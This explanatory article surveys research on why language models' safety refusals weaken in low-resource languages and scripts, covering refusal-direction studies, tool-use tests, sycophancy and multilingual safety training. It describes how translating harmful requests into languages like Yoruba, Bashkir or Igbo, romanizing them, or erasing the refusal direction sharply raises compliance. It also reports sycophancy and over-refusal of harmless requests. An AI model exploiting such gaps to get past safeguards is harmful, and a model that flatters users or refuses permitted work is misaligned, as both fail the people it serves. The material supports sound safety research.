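According to *Minionese*, Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that models gave unsafe output about three times as often in low-resource languages, which have little digital text, as in high-resource ones.

For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, researchers used Google Translate to put 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages. They translated the replies back into English, and a classifier decided whether the model had refused. The table shows how often three models complied in six of the 14 languages:

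| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Yoruba has by far the highest rates, although it uses Latin letters. Llama's rate for Korean is also high, even though there is plenty of Korean text online.

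*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5 14B with three languages written in Cyrillic. The model complied with 4.9% of requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and 92.0% in Tajik (a close relative of Persian).

These rates overstate the harm because they count every reply that isn't a refusal, including confused ones. Ivanova measured successful attacks separately, and the rate in Belarusian was only about 16%. The translations may also contain errors. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three languages, checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir.

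### The English refusal direction in other languages

A refusal direction computed from English requests also controls refusal in other languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that erasing this direction raised compliance in every language tested. Gemma's compliance in Yoruba, for example, rose from 57% to 87%. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai had similar effects. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba.

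Ivanova found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows compliance before and after each change:

| Language | Unchanged model | English direction erased | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% |

Erasing the direction seems to do little in Bashkir and Tajik, but the model rarely refused in these languages to begin with. Ivanova therefore calculates the share of the remaining refusals that disappear, where c is the compliance rate:

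Δ = (c after − c before) / (1 − c before)

For Bashkir, this gives (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.81. The few refusals the model gives in Bashkir mostly depend on the same direction as its English refusals.

Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik worked badly, even in their own languages. Erasing the Bashkir direction should have raised compliance in Bashkir, but lowered it from 87.9% to 72.2%. Ivanova concludes that a language produces a useful direction only if the model refuses fairly often in that language. The choice of layer may also matter. At layer 30, which Ivanova used for English, the Bashkir direction is almost at right angles to the English one, but the two are more alike in layers 35 to 40.

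So the model can refuse in Bashkir, but harmful requests seldom trigger a refusal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* attributes this kind of failure to weak separation between harmful and harmless requests inside the model. It measures separation with the silhouette score, which for each request is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the request's average distance to the other requests in its own group, and b is its average distance to those in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

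Ivanova's results fit the explanation. The average score falls from 0.356 in English to 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. The earlier results for Llama 3.1 fit it less well. Yoruba scored 0.317 and German only 0.218, yet Llama complied with 82.9% of the requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

The missing refusal signal in Bashkir could come from fragmentation, a lack of safety training, or both. When researchers retokenized English requests, OLMo 2 7B lost its refusal signal in much the same way, and adding the refusal direction restored most refusals.

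### Scarce text and missing safety training

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave 296 harmful requests, each with a web address, to ten models that can fetch web pages, and recorded whether each model fetched the page. On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of the same requests in six other languages.

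Four closed models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, a Nigerian language. For harmful requests, their rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so a general increase in tool use in other languages doesn't explain the difference.

The increase was larger for languages with less text in mC4, a public web corpus:

| Language | Increase over English (percentage points) | Text in mC4 (billions of tokens) |
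|---|---|---|
| Haitian Creole | 30.2 | 0.2 |
| Lao | 28.3 | 0.1 |
| Igbo | 27.5 | 0.09 |
| Swahili | 18.9 | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 11.0 | 24 |
| Chinese | 7.0 | 39 |
| English | 0 | 2,733 |

The correlation between the increase and the logarithm of corpus size is about −0.97, whether or not English is included. *TukaBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern among African languages written in Latin letters, with fewer harmful answers and fewer confused or off-topic ones in languages with more resources.

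Unfortunately, all three explanations predict this pattern. When a language has little text online, the model has less to learn from, developers are less likely to include the language in safety training, and the tokenizer learns fewer merges for it.

To separate poor understanding from missing safety training, Nawal and colleagues had each model summarise the requests in English and say whether they were harmful. Four small open models identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% of those in Igbo, so they often fetched pages for requests they didn't understand.

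The closed models understood much more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the goal of 99.0% of the requests in Lao and labelled 73.0% of them harmful, compared with 83.8% in English. Yet it fetched the page for every Lao request and for only 39.5% of the English ones. Poor comprehension can't explain this gap. It looks more like mismatched generalization, in which the model's abilities extend further than its safety training. But the result doesn't rule out the tokenizer as a cause, because retokenization can also damage refusal more than understanding.

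A model can also have a low harm rate in a language because it handles that language poorly. Nawal and colleagues required the small models to answer in Chinese or Hindi, then used another model to classify 200 of their non-harmful answers. Only 40.0% were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model cited language difficulties or failed to produce a usable answer.

### Bytes per character

Nawal and colleagues tested the tokenizer explanation by comparing each language's average bytes per character with how often the models fetched the page. They found almost no relationship (r = −0.16, p = 0.74). Igbo averages 1.14 bytes per character, close to English, but has one of the largest gaps.

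This result counts against the idea that models refuse less because a script takes more bytes to store. Ivanova's results also do, since Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik all use Cyrillic letters of two bytes each, yet the model's compliance ranged from 24.7% to 92.0%.

But UTF-8 sets the number of bytes per character, so that number is the same whichever tokenizer a model uses. The number of tokens per word depends on the tokenizer's training text, as Dobrovolskyi's experiment with Ukrainian showed, so Igbo words could split into many tokens even though they use Latin letters.

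Seven languages is also a very small sample. By the usual approximation, a correlation of −0.16 from seven points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.81 to 0.67, so even a fairly strong relationship could have gone unnoticed.

### Changing the script and translating first

In another test, Nawal and colleagues converted the Hindi and Chinese requests to Latin letters. They also translated requests back into English before the model saw them. The table shows how often the four closed models fetched the page for harmful requests. For the original English requests, the rate was 39.1%.

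| Language | Usual script | Latin letters | Translated into English first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 43.9% | 74.4% | 45.6% |
| Hindi | 43.4% | 69.7% | 42.1% |
| Swahili | 55.0% | already Latin | 42.7% |
| Igbo | 73.3% | already Latin | 50.0% |

Writing the requests in Latin letters made the gap much larger, so a non-Latin script can't be its only cause. Nawal and colleagues conclude that the gap remains without the original scripts, but their result also shows how much the written form matters. With the language and the request unchanged, the rate rose by 26 to 31 points, about as much as the average increase for Igbo.

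The experiment can't show why. Romanized text is rarer than text in the usual script, so the models have seen less of it and probably had little safety training on it. It is also split into different tokens, which the researchers didn't count. Pinyin, the romanization they used for Chinese, may also be harder to understand because many characters share the same spelling.

Translating the requests back into English before the model reads them removes the foreign-language tokens. Nawal and colleagues point out that a gap remains, but it shrank from 34.2 to 10.9 points in Igbo and from 15.9 to 3.6 in Swahili. Most of the gap in these two languages therefore depends on the model reading Igbo or Swahili. The rest probably comes from changes in wording, since each request was translated twice. Translating back didn't reduce the small gap in Chinese at all, so that gap may be mostly an effect of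 translation.

### Unknown tokens in Indian languages

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested whether models behave consistently across 12 South Asian languages. They gave ten models 500 prompts in each language, and another model labelled every answer safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. Only 12.8% of prompts received the same label in all 12 languages.

This sounds worse than it is, because one different label among a prompt's 12 versions counts as disagreement. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would agree only about 12% of the time. Some of the disagreement also comes from the labelling, since the judge's agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to good (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

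Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked whether tokenizers failed to recognise the scripts. They encoded 5,000 prompts with the tokenizers of IndicBERT and XLM-R, two multilingual models, and found no unknown tokens in any of the 12 languages. The tokenizers averaged 1.33 and 1.47 tokens per word.

This barely tests fragmentation. None of the ten models uses either tokenizer, so the low token counts don't show how the prompts were split for those models. A tokenizer can also fragment text heavily without producing unknown tokens, as TinyLlama's does in Kannada. Encoding the same prompts with the tested models' own tokenizers, where these are public, would have been more informative.

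### Evidence for the tokenizer

The best evidence on the other side concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) showed six open models opinions in 38 languages. For each opinion, they compared the average log-probability per token of two prepared replies, one agreeing and one not, and counted the model as sycophantic if the agreeing reply scored higher.

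Models were more sycophantic in languages with little training data. For example, Mistral 7B favoured the agreeing reply 28.0% of the time in high-resource languages and 57.2% in a group that includes Lao, Khmer and Burmese. In general-purpose models, sycophancy also rose with the number of tokens per word.

Two models, Gemma 3 and the Indian model Sarvam-M, broke the pattern and were about as sycophantic in low-resource languages such as Hindi and Tamil as in high-resource ones. Shah and colleagues attribute this to vocabularies that handle Indian scripts well and call it causal evidence of the tokenizer's effect. But the developers also trained these models on more text in those languages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training data.

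A model that understood neither reply might choose the agreeing one about half the time, so a rise from 28% to 57% could partly reflect guessing. But guessing can't explain every case, because some models chose the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on safety-related topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

Shah and colleagues also report that adding language family and script to their statistical model greatly improved its fit. But with 10 families and 18 scripts to describe only 38 languages, the fit would have improved substantially regardless of whether either affects sycophancy. And even a causal effect of the tokenizer on sycophancy might not extend to refusal of harmful requests.

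### Models that are less safe in English

Some newer results suggest that fragmentation isn't the main cause of unsafe answers, because they don't find English to be the safest language. Tokenizers usually split English least, so English should nearly always be safest if fragmentation were the main cause.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested closed models from five companies in ten languages. It counted each model at each randomness setting as a separate configuration. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. These 22 include all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, so far fewer than 22 different models were least safe in English.

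Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Poor comprehension doesn't seem to explain the lower Bengali rate, since an audit found signs of it in only 2.2% of Grok's replies. Bengali almost certainly takes more tokens per word than English, so splitting words into more tokens doesn't always weaken refusal.

Zhang and colleagues use a statistical model from educational testing to separate several sources of failure:

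P(safe) = σ(αᵢ [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

Here θⱼ is the general safety of model j, and δⱼL adjusts it for language L. βᵢ is how hard request i is to refuse in English, γL is the general difficulty of the language, and τᵢL is the extra difficulty of this request in this language. αᵢ measures how well the request distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translations are probably not the main reason that particular requests fail in particular languages. But if a tokenizer splits a whole language badly, γ and δ combine that effect with those of scarce text and missing safety training, so we can use the model to identify difficult languages but not to determine which of these causes is responsible.

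Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared recent open models on 200 harmful English requests and on versions of them in 60 languages:

| Model | Unsafe answers, English | Unsafe answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
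| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

The versions also differ in some details of the request, so language isn't the only change. The last column probably overstates how often models refuse harmless requests, because human reviewers agreed only 65% of the time that a request was harmless.

OLMo has a clear gap in refusal between languages, while Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS have almost none. Refusal can evidently carry over to many languages, including some that these models' tokenizers presumably split into small pieces. But GPT-OSS also refuses many harmless requests, which makes its low rate of complying with harmful ones less impressive.

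Qwen3.5's low rate didn't hold when Nawal and colleagues let it fetch web pages. After fetching, 34.7% of its answers to English requests were harmful, compared with 43.0% to 54.6% in the other languages. Closed models have also improved. *TukaBench* reports that GPT-5.2 gave fewer harmful and fewer confused answers than GPT-4o in every language tested. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

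### Training refusal in more languages

The most direct remedy is to include more languages in safety training. Neuwinger and colleagues produced more than a million training prompts in 44 languages by translating the general wording of a request and then filling in the details. Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart with the same general wording, so the model has to learn what makes a request harmful. They report that training on these prompts made models safer outside English and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

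The results depend on the model and the languages in the training data. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) used examples of good and bad responses in 12 European languages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model stayed safe across languages, but smaller models did worse in the low-resource ones. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes training aimed at the parts of a model that support safety in several languages. Training on high-resource languages alone worked less well, but still left Gemma 2 9B with only 1.16% unsafe answers on one test.

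Other methods use the model's behavior in its dominant language as a guide. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes one called MPO, which trains the model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones as strongly in other languages as in the dominant one. This resembles consistency training for retokenized prompts, except that the two versions of a request are in different languages.

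None of these methods needs a new tokenizer, so a model can learn to refuse requests even in a language that its tokenizer fragments. Fragmentation may still have weakened refusal before the training. Altered segmentation was certainly the reason OLMo failed to refuse retokenized English requests, and consistency training restored refusal there without changing the tokenizer.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

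Researchers could adapt the test from *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* by splitting English requests into as many tokens per word as Yoruba has. If the model then complied as often as it does in Yoruba, fragmentation would be enough to produce the gap. But the test would probably exaggerate the tokenizer's effect, because the model never trained on English split this way, whereas Yoruba's short tokens are its normal input.

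Researchers could also use existing results to check whether, within one language, models refuse less often when a request has more tokens per word. This would hold the language and its share of the training data fixed. However, as with Ghosh and Jyothi's science questions, rarer words could explain part of any effect.

A decisive experiment would have to train new models. Four would be enough for a start:

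| | Safety training in English only | Safety training in all test languages |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer trained mostly on English | Model A | Model B |
| Tokenizer trained equally on all test languages | Model C | Model D |

All four models would need the same design and the same pretraining text. If C refused much more often than A in Yoruba, the tokenizer would be an important cause. If B did and C didn't, the main cause would be the lack of safety training in Yoruba. To test whether scarce text was a cause, the researchers would repeat the experiment with more Yoruba in the pretraining data.

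The TokSuite models come close to this design, but they were trained on different amounts of text and would still need safety training. Native speakers should translate the requests, and the researchers should count refusals, harmful answers and confused answers separately. They should also include harmless requests, because without them a model that refused everything in Yoruba would appear safe.
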